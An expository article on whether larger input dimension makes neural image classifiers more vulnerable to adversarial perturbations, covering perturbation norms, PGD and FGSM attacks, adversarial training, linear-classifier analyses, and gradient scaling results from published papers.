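# Does higher input dimension make neural image classifiers more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations?

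## Input dimension and how to compare perturbations across image sizes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "seven" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled pictures to make the network give the right labels. The network's input is a list of brightness values, one for every pixel in every colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of that list is the input dimension, d, which equals the image's height times its width, in pixels, times the number of colour channels.

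Most of the research uses a few standard image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, so the input dimension d is 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, at 32 × 32 pixels with three channels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is a far larger set of photographs, and its best-known task has 1,000 classes. The original images vary in size, and researchers commonly reduce them to 224 × 224 crops with three channels, so d = 150,528, which is 192 times the MNIST value. Geometrically, each image is a point in d-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label.

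Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggested that a high input dimension d is a weakness in itself, because tiny changes at many pixels add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, also found that vulnerability grows with d, but they remarked that this is counterintuitive, since a sharper picture ought to be easier to classify. Settling the question requires comparing small changes to a small image with small changes to a large one, and the usual measures of "small" themselves depend on d.

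### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes could make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published in 2013) studied the same weakness as a computer security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and exploited it to fool classifiers of handwritten digits and detectors of malicious PDF files.

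These changes are effective because of their direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes chosen to cause errors reduced its accuracy to zero, although their typical size was about a sixteenth that of the noise.

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated measure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, uses budgets from earlier work that were meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. The usual budget is 8/255 at each pixel value for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files normally store brightness in 256 levels, so a change of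 1/255 is one level. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes these budgets, arguing that attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them.

The standard way to find a damaging change within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

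x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value in the list increases. The attack moves every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves the picture back inside the budget if the step took it outside, and the cycle repeats. Biggio and colleagues had already used a version of this attack. They used gradient descent to lower the malware detector's score, and projected the altered sample back whenever it moved beyond a maximum distance.

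Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked pictures. During training, the engineer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the engineer chooses the network's parameters to minimise the average loss after an attacker has maximised the loss on each picture.

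How well a defence works is usually reported as robust accuracy, ideally the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower the count. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as resolution rises, so a trend in measured robustness across resolutions may come partly from the attack.

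Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2017, when the best network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The most robust entry listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% at the same budget and 93.6% on unaltered images.

### Norms and the conversion between them

The perturbation δ is the list of d changes that the attacker makes. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8/255 at once, whereas an ℓ2 budget must be shared among the values.

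A third measure, the per-pixel error (mean squared error, or MSE), is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by d, so it averages the squared entries instead of summing them.

Suppose now that the attacker changes every value by the same amount c, up or down. The ℓ∞ norm is c, whatever the size of the image. The squares add up to d·c², so the ℓ2 norm is c√d. Dividing d·c² by d gives a per-pixel error of c², and d has dropped out again. For a change of one brightness level, c = 1/255, the figures are these:

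| Images | d | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | Per-pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.0039 | 0.11 | 0.000015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 0.000015 |
| ImageNet crop | 150,528 | 0.0039 | 1.52 | 0.000015 |

The same invisible change is nearly fourteen times as long, in the ℓ2 norm, on an ImageNet crop as on an MNIST digit.

The rule extends to the whole family of ℓp norms, in which one raises the size of each change to the power p, adds, and takes the p-th root. An even change of size c then has norm (d·c^p)^(1/p) = c·d^(1/p). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accordingly scale their budgets as

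ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

with ε_∞ held constant across image sizes. With p = 2 this is the √d of the table, and as p grows without limit the factor shrinks to 1. They add that the scaling preserves the average signal-to-noise ratio. The ℓ2 norm of the picture grows as √d too, so the perturbation stays the same fraction of it.

This conversion is exact only when all values change by the same amount, which makes the ℓ2 norm √d times the ℓ∞ norm. When the attacker alters a single value, the two norms are equal. The ℓ2 norm otherwise falls between these two extremes. For an ImageNet crop, √d is about 388, so two attacks with the same ℓ∞ norm can differ in ℓ2 norm by up to that factor.

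An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows photographs altered by perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 10. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour crop, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by between six and seven brightness levels. On an MNIST digit, it would change each pixel by 91 levels, more than a third of the way from black to white.

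### Three readings of "more vulnerable"

A paper that reports greater vulnerability at larger image sizes may mean any of the following:

- The ℓ2 distance from a typical image to the nearest error is smaller.
- The per-pixel error that an attacker needs is smaller.
- Robust accuracy at a fixed ℓ∞ budget is lower.

To measure distance or per-pixel error, researchers search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each image. To measure robust accuracy, they fix the perturbation budget in advance and count the images it mislabels. When the input dimension d is fixed, ℓ2 distance and per-pixel error rank perturbations the same way because each determines the other, but their rankings can differ across image sizes.

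A classifier design might have its nearest error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 for both 64 × 64 colour images (d = 12,288) and 128 × 128 ones (d = 49,152). Its robustness is then the same at both sizes when measured by ℓ2 distance, but the mean squared error per input value at the point of failure drops to a quarter, from about 0.000013 to 0.0000033, because d has quadrupled.

The effect of image size on robust accuracy depends on how the damaging change is distributed across the image's values. If the classifier is linear and weights all values equally, the smallest successful attack changes every value by the same amount, which is 0.92 of a brightness level on the small image and 0.46 on the large one. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 levels is therefore enough to make the classifier misclassify the large image but not the small one. If the classifier instead relies on a single value, the attacker has to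 change that value by 0.4 at either size. Robust accuracy at any given ℓ∞ budget is then the same for both sizes, even though the per-pixel error on the large image is a quarter of that on the small one.

Something close to this turns up in real measurements. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained an undefended MobileNet, a compact network, on food photographs at several resolutions, and recorded the per-pixel error within which 90% of attacks succeeded. Between 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels it fell from 0.0000125 to 0.0000030, roughly fourfold. Multiply by d and take the square root, and the corresponding ℓ2 distances are 0.39 and 0.38. By one measure the larger images are four times as fragile and by the other there is next to no difference. (These are two separately trained networks, so a small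 difference would mean little anyway.)

Any such result can be compared with the case where ℓ2 distance stays constant, in which per-pixel error falls in proportion to 1/d. A steeper fall means that errors have moved closer in ℓ2 distance, and a shallower one means that they have moved further away.

Which measure is better depends on the question. Per-pixel error seems better for judging whether a person would notice the change, since it does not grow merely because there are more pixels to sum over, but it is only a rough guide. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose scaling rule holds per-pixel error constant, say that finding a norm faithful to human perception would be a project in its own right. The ℓ2 distance suits the geometric question of how far a point is from the border of its region, which is the subject of some of the theorems.

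### Ways of changing the input dimension

The simplest way to enlarge an image is to replace each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, as Shafahi and colleagues did with MNIST. This multiplies d by b² but leaves the rest of the data unchanged, including the digits, the labels, the amount of detail, and the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which the images vary). Enlarging a perturbation in the same way preserves its ℓ∞ norm and per-pixel error but multiplies its ℓ2 norm by b, so a fair ℓ2 comparison must also multiply the perturbation budget by b. The enlarged images are less realistic, however, because real high-resolution photographs contain detail that small ones lack, and copying pixels adds none.

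Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started from detailed photographs and shrank them, which keeps the scenes, labels and training/test split the same at every size. But shrinking a photograph removes fine texture, so the larger images have both more pixels and more detail, and an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other.

The loss of detail also affects accuracy before any attack, which makes robust accuracy harder to interpret. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images times the share of correct answers that survive the attack. For example, a network for large images that is right 90% of the time and loses 40% of its correct answers under attack has a robust accuracy of 54%. A network for small images that is right 70% of the time and loses 30% of its correct answers has a robust accuracy of 49%. The large-image network has the higher robust accuracy even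 though the attack overturns a larger share of its correct answers.

Comparing different datasets is the least controlled way to test the effect of input dimension, because the datasets also differ in other ways. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the common belief that high-dimensional classifiers are easier to fool comes partly from such a comparison, in which networks for ImageNet are easier to fool than networks for MNIST. But MNIST has ten classes of white strokes on black, while ImageNet has a thousand classes of cluttered colour photographs, and researchers train different networks on them.

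The budget usually differs as well. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The larger MNIST budget is more than 76 times the TinyImageNet one. Each budget may suit its dataset, but the resulting accuracies are not directly comparable across datasets.

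Classifiers for datasets with equal or nearly equal d can differ greatly in vulnerability because of other differences between the datasets. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (d = 3,136), both with ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. In leaderboard figures collected by Bunzel, adversarially trained models average 32.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 53.44% on CIFAR-10, both at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, where a standard crop has 49 times as many input values, the average is 46.69%, higher than on CIFAR-100, but at half the budget. Croce and colleagues note that d also varies within the ImageNet list, because different models take images at different resolutions.

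## A linear classifier with more and more pixels

The effect of input dimension is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the d pixel values by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses between two labels according to the sign of the total:

score(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

Training sets the weights and the constant. Attacking such a classifier takes no search, because the best perturbation has a formula.

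### How small changes add up

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image. If the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε, the best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Each pixel value then contributes ε|w_i|, and the whole perturbation, ε·sign(w), raises the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · d · (average size of a weight)

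The sum has d terms, none of them negative. If typical weights keep their size as images grow, the shift grows in proportion to d while the change at any one pixel stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concludes that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Image files discard differences smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier should not respond to them, but a linear classifier must respond if enough of them shift its output in the same direction. The paper calls this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. The classifier reacts to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when the picture contains much stronger patterns.

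They tried the formula on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The model was trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. An ε that large changes each pixel by about 64 brightness levels, which is plainly visible. They defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the altered digits easily. All of the images had 784 pixels, so the experiment could not test whether larger images would make the classifier more vulnerable.

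### Why the shift grows as √d

In practice, the weights shrink as the number of pixels grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that engineers normally start a network with random weights whose variance is one divided by the number of inputs, here 1/d. This keeps the output on the same scale for any d, because the variance of a sum of d independent terms with equal variance is d times the variance of one term. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, so the shift grows as d/√d = √d.

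For weights from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1/d, the average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d. The attacker's shift is therefore about 0.80·ε·√d. With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Images | d | Shift with the attacker's signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet crop | 150,528 | 31 | 0.1 |

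The last column is for random changes, where each value is equally likely to go up or down by ε. About half the terms are then negative, so most of the sum cancels. The sum's standard deviation is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and that norm is close to 1 at every size. The attacker's shift grows about fourteenfold between MNIST and ImageNet. Without the correction, it would have grown 192-fold, to about 430.

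The largest possible shift grows at the same rate under every ℓp norm if the budget scales as ε_p = ε_∞·d^(1/p). Under an ℓp budget, this shift is ε_p times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q = 1 for ℓ∞ and q = 2 for ℓ2. For weights of typical size |w|, the ℓq norm is about d^(1/q)·|w|, so the largest shift is about ε_∞·d·|w| for every p. Typical weights would have to shrink as 1/d to keep the shift constant as images grow, but the usual starting weights shrink only as 1/√d.

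Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this single neuron to give intuition, then prove √d growth for a wide class of deep networks before training, which may change the weights a great deal.

### Whether the score of the clean image keeps pace

Whether a shift of 31 changes the classification depends on the unaltered image's score. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that this score is also a sum of d terms. If the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same as the image grows, both the shift and the score grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays constant and the larger image is no easier to attack.

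To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by linear interpolation, which multiplies d by 51. They added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. Both classifiers misclassified 2.7% of the unaltered digits. Moving the test digits along the weight vector caused 99% of them to be misclassified at an ℓ2 distance of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones.

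By ℓ2 distance, the large digits were almost seven times as robust. Dividing this distance by √d gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, which was 0.164 for the small digits and 0.155 for the large ones, or about 42 and 40 brightness levels. The attack was therefore about equally visible at both sizes. On this measure, the extra pixels made the classifier only slightly more fragile, far less than the roughly sevenfold (√51) increase that the √d rule would suggest.

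Both calculations are correct, and they differ in what they assume about the weights. An attack under an ℓ∞ budget overturns the label once ε·Σ|w_i| exceeds the size of the clean score, so the smallest budget that works is

ε_min = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

This fraction depends on how much the products w_i·x_i in the clean score add up instead of cancelling. The size of the weights does not matter by itself, because doubling all the weights and b leaves the fraction unchanged.

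In an untrained classifier with random weights, a real photograph is no better aligned with the weights than noise is, so most of the pixels' contributions to its score cancel. With weight variance 1/d and b = 0, the typical clean score equals the root-mean-square brightness of the image, however many pixels it has. If that brightness is 0.5, the attacker needs an ε of about 0.022 at d = 784, which is nearly six brightness levels, but only 0.0016 at d = 150,528, which is less than half a level. The objection therefore fails for random weights, and vulnerability grows as √d.

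The opposite case is an image enlarged by copying each pixel into a b × b block. If the old classifier's weights are each divided equally among the b² copies, every image keeps its score and the sum of the absolute weights stays the same, so ε_min is unchanged. The objection holds exactly here, because each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/d, the rate needed to keep the shift constant. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary grows b-fold. For Tanay and Griffin's enlargement, this predicts a distance of 4.6 × 200/28, or about 33, close to the 31 they measured.

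Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, even at d = 10,000. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class gave weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change of about 0.5 at each of 5,000 pixels, which would make the image ambiguous to a person too. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but it disproves the claim that linearity and many dimensions are sufficient for adversarial examples to exist.

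An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), also linked robustness to the classes. It derived a general upper bound on robustness and worked it out for linear and quadratic classifiers. It attributed adversarial instability to classifiers that are too inflexible for the difficulty of their task, and measured that difficulty by how distinguishable the classes are. If larger images also make the classes easier to distinguish, the clean score can grow along with the effect of the perturbation.

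Whether this happens in practice depends on which weights training selects, since many weight vectors classify the training images equally well. Adding to w a pattern that is orthogonal to every training image leaves their scores unchanged, but it increases the norm of w and so brings the boundary closer. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give an example in which all the data lie on a single line through the origin and the label depends on which side of the origin a point is on. A weight vector with a component of 0.1 along the line and 0.9 perpendicular to it still labels every point correctly, but a data point at distance 1 from the origin lies only 0.11 from the classifier's boundary.

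Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and offer it as their own explanation of adversarial examples. They found that regularisation, the penalty on large weights during training, controls how far the boundary tilts. With a strong penalty, the support vector machine came to resemble a classifier that compares a digit with the average 3 and the average 7. With a weak one, it overfitted the training data and had much stronger adversarial examples. The conditions of the enlarged-digit test therefore favoured their objection, because its classifiers were regularised strongly enough for their weights to look like the average 3 minus the average 7. They note that less regularisation would have lowered the 2.7% error rate. A larger image also offers more directions in which the data hardly vary, so a weakly regularised classifier has more room to tilt.

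*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the same idea to deep networks, conjecturing that standard training tilts a network's boundary along low-variance directions of the data and that adversarial training removes the tilt. If so, Tanay and Griffin's objection should apply better to adversarially trained networks than to ordinary ones.

Dai and Gifford (2021) go further in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, writing that high-dimensional dot products are neither necessary nor sufficient to explain adversarial images. The example of the black and white half-images does show that they are not sufficient. But a high input dimension can still make a linear classifier more vulnerable, as it does when the weights are random.

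### Adversarial changes compared with random noise

The coin-tossing column of the table raises the separate question of how much larger random noise must be than adversarial noise to change a label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) answered it in terms of ℓ2 distance in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the nearest error is at distance r from an image, random noise must move the image a distance of about √d · r to change the label a linear classifier gives it. For an ImageNet crop, that is 388 times as far.

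They also considered an attacker partway between the two, who receives a random m-dimensional subspace (the set of all combinations of m random directions) and may choose the worst perturbation inside it. The distance is then about

√(d/m) · r

The formula follows from projecting the weight vector onto the subspace. A random m-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction m/d of the vector's squared length, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The distance to the boundary grows by the inverse factor, √(d/m). It is r when m = d, where the attacker can perturb the image in any direction, and about √d · r when m = 1, where the direction is random, although for such small m it varies a good deal from one draw to the next. In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as large, which may still be too small to see.

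A deep network's boundary may bend, so the result also requires a limit on its curvature, which is defined through the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. The permitted curvature is proportional to m/d. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the ball's radius must be at least roughly 500 times the distance r. This is a demanding condition, and the curvature could not be measured directly in so many dimensions. The paper instead plots two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where the regions of three or more classes met.

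The measured distances agreed closely with the formula. The experiments used LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet, averaging over 1,000 images for each. As m/d ranged from 1 down to 1/100, the measured ratio of distances divided by √(d/m), which would be 1 if the prediction were perfect, averaged between 1.00 and 1.10. In another experiment, the subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with d about 228 times m. A barely visible pattern of these words changed a network's label to "Pineapple". *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis of random noise to noise spread uniformly over an ℓp ball and to Gaussian noise, and again found that the bounds accurately predicted the behaviour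 of deep networks.

The gap between random and adversarial noise also explains why training on random noise is a poor defence. Random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so it seldom produces a difficult training example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a network for MNIST misclassified 89.4% of digits under a one-step attack at ε = 0.25. After training on digits with a random +ε or −ε at each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked digits reduced the figure to 17.9%.

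The √d gap is a ratio that can widen because random noise becomes less harmful, so it doesn't prove that larger images are more fragile. Fawzi and colleagues describe the result as a "blessing of dimensionality", since a classifier can withstand random noise even when its boundary is very close. For Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, √d went from 28 to 200, so the gap became seven times as wide, while the adversarial change per pixel stayed almost the same.

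### How linear a deep network is

The one-step attack in that experiment is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which amounts to a single PGD step of size ε. It applies the linear formula to networks, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. At ε = 0.1, it made a network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images. The authors had rescaled the pixel values, so this ε is not a tenth of the brightness range. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near an image.

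Many modern networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with a different linear function in each. Petersen and Zech prove that the linear formula holds as long as the attack stays inside one such region, so the ℓ2 perturbation needed is just over the size of the score divided by the length of its gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that the path crossed many regions, generally more than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

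That conclusion seems too strong to me, or at least it needs another measurement. A path can cross a hundred regions whose linear functions are nearly identical, and the network will behave along it much as if there were only one region. Counting the crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched their experiments, and Fawzi and colleagues' slices show nearly flat boundaries. Both results give decent support to approximate linearity, although exact linearity is clearly false.

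### Attackers who control only some of the values

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of the linear formula in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They kept the image size fixed and varied the number of dimensions the attacker could change. They had in mind practical systems with several kinds of input, where an attacker may have access to, say, 50 of 500 values.

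For each test image they drew a random subspace V, usually by choosing at random which pixel values the attacker could change, and ran 16 steps of PGD inside it. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST, a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, and the widely used 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet. None of the networks was adversarially trained. On the first two datasets they tried 32 budgets and 32 values of dim V, the dimension of the subspace. On ImageNet they were limited to eight of each, on a sample of 10,000 images.

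With some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the edge of its budget, which would have made the attack look weaker than it was. The experiments therefore used step sizes adjusted to the budget and, for ℓ∞ attacks, to dim V. An attack counted as successful if the network misclassified the image afterward, even if it had also misclassified the unaltered image. Since ResNet-50 correctly classified about 73% of unaltered images, its success curve starts at around 27%.

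Taking pixels away from the attacker made little difference at first. Success fell substantially only when dim V dropped below about 10% of d. And when the authors plotted success against

ε · (dim V / d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

the separate curves for different values of dim V fell almost on top of one another. For ℓ∞ attacks the exponent is 1, so an attacker with a tenth of the values needs ten times the budget. For ℓ2 attacks it is 1/2, and the same attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget. The pattern held for all three networks. On MNIST, the authors also drew subspaces in completely random directions, instead of selecting pixels, and obtained similar ℓ2 results.

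A linear classifier would behave this way. The attack succeeds when |w·x + b| is at most ε times the ℓq norm of the weights on the pixel values the attacker can change. That norm is the q-th root of a sum of |w_i|^q. A random selection of pixel values contains on average a fraction dim V/d of the full sum, so its norm is about (dim V/d)^(1/q) times the full norm. For p = 2 this is the √(d/m) law again, expressed as a success rate instead of a distance.

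The formula also explains the 10% threshold and suggests that it depends on the perturbation budget and the network. If the budget is many times larger than an undefended network can withstand, a tenth of its effective size is still enough to fool the network on most images. If the budget is only just sufficient, or the network has had adversarial training, the attack's success rate should start to fall much sooner.

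The pattern does not hold for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. The exponent 1/q is then zero, so the formula predicts that dim V makes no difference. But in a linear model, the best ℓ1 attack puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, and a small random selection will probably miss that pixel. Godfrey and colleagues derived a correction from the expected size of the largest weight in a sample, but it matched only part of the data. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate sometimes fell as the budget rose, which suggests that PGD was working badly.

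They also compared their results with the geometric bounds of Shafahi and colleagues, which they read as implying that success under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets is independent of dim V. They did not call this a contradiction, because those bounds come from a chain of inequalities and were never meant to predict success rates.

Godfrey and colleagues take the agreement with the linear model as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. They also suggest that confining the attacker to a subspace is effectively equivalent to having data in a smaller input space. The data support local linearity much better than this equivalence. Changing only the attacker's subspace leaves the network and its score for the clean image unchanged, whereas a classifier for smaller images has different weights and may give different clean scores.

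With the Gaussian weights from the table, an attacker who controls 784 randomly chosen inputs of a 150,528-input classifier can shift the score by about 0.16 at ε = 0.1. If the classifier has only 784 inputs, the same attacker can shift it by 2.2, because each weight is about fourteen times as large. The gap is larger for Tanay and Griffin's digits. Enlarging them 51-fold hardly changed the perturbation needed per pixel, but by Godfrey and colleagues' formula, an attacker confined to one in 51 of the enlarged pixels would need 51 times the ℓ∞ budget.

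## CIFAR-10 images enlarged up to eightfold

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the √d rate from a linear classifier with random weights to untrained deep networks. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to eight times their original width to test whether the rate still holds after training.

### From the gradient to the damage

Their calculation starts from the loss instead of the label. Close to an image x, the loss L is nearly linear in the perturbation:

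L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ

This has the same form as a linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the worst perturbation follows from the same formula. Under an ℓp budget ε_p, it raises the loss by about

ε_p · ‖∇L‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant gradient norm is therefore the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call the average increase in loss the adversarial damage.

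The approximation ignores curvature, which might matter for real attacks. To test whether it did, the researchers trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They used several training methods, including direct penalties on the gradient and adversarial training with PGD. They then attacked every network with PGD, with changes limited to 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 levels. The share of images whose predicted label changed depended almost entirely on the network's average gradient norm, regardless of the training method. Single-step attacks and DeepFool had different success rates but showed the same relation to the gradient.

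The same approximation shows what adversarial training does. If half of the training loss comes from the clean image and half from the attacked one, the total is roughly

L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇L‖_q

The training budget ε therefore acts as the strength of a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call it the regularisation strength and varied it along with image size in the main experiment.

### Why the number of paths cancels

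In an untrained network, the way engineers choose the starting weights determines how the gradient depends on d. Under He initialisation, the usual choice, each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron. Each neuron is followed by a ReLU, a function that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that any two weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated, and that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights. The last assumption can't be exactly true, since the weights determine which neurons are off, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier work that found it a very good approximation at initialisation.

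The derivative of one output score with respect to one pixel value is, by the chain rule, a sum over all paths through the network from the pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if any ReLU on the path is off. Because the weights have random signs, the cross-terms between different paths average to zero, so the mean square of the derivative is the number of paths times the mean square of a single path's contribution. Each step along a path multiplies that contribution's mean square by 1/n, a factor of 2/n for the weight times ½ for the chance that the ReLU is on.

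In a network with 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, and one output, each pixel value has 100 × 50 = 5,000 paths to the output, and the mean square of each path is 1/(3,072 × 100 × 50). Multiplying the two gives 1/3,072, or 1/d. (The output neuron normally has no ReLU, but this changes the result only by a constant factor.) Widening a hidden layer or adding another multiplies the number of paths and divides the mean square of each by the same factor, so the result depends only on the input dimension.

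A typical entry of the gradient is therefore about 1/√d. The gradient has d entries, so its ℓ2 norm is about 1 for any image size, and its ℓ1 norm is about √d. With a fixed change per pixel, the damage grows as √d, and as in the linear case, this rate is the same whichever norm is used.

Counting paths is harder in a convolutional network, because neurons connect only to small patches of the layer before. The proof therefore uses a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back along a randomly chosen incoming connection until it reaches a pixel value. The probability of following a given path is the product of the 1/n factors along it, which is the path's mean square from the earlier calculation. The walk always ends at one of the d pixel values, so the probabilities of all the paths sum to 1. If every pixel value connects to the output in a statistically similar way, the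 paths to each one contribute 1/d of that total. Convolutional networks meet this condition except near the edges of the image.

To get from the scores to the loss, the proof adds a factor for the network's confidence. If q_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and c is the correct class, each entry of the loss gradient has variance

[(1 − q_c)² + the sum of q_k² over the wrong classes] / d

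The bracketed expression is 0.9 for an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. It approaches 0 as the network's probability for the right class approaches 1, and 2 as its probability for a single wrong class approaches 1.

### Average pooling and residual connections

Some common components, such as average pooling, break the assumption about the starting weights. An average-pooling layer replaces each block of *a* values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1/*a*, whereas random weights would have a typical size of about 1/√*a*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that each such layer reduces the gradient by a factor of √*a*. If a network shrinks the image to a single value per channel by average pooling alone, the gradient no longer grows with *d*. For example, when an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a *b* × *b* block, √*d* grows by a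 factor of *b*, and averaging over the *b*² copies reduces the gradient by the same factor.

After training, the advantage was smaller than the theorem predicts. The researchers trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with each of three ways of shrinking the image: average pooling, max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each block) and strided convolution (which skips positions). Accuracy on clean images was nearly the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, but their gradients were about ten times as large after training as before, an increase the researchers could not explain.

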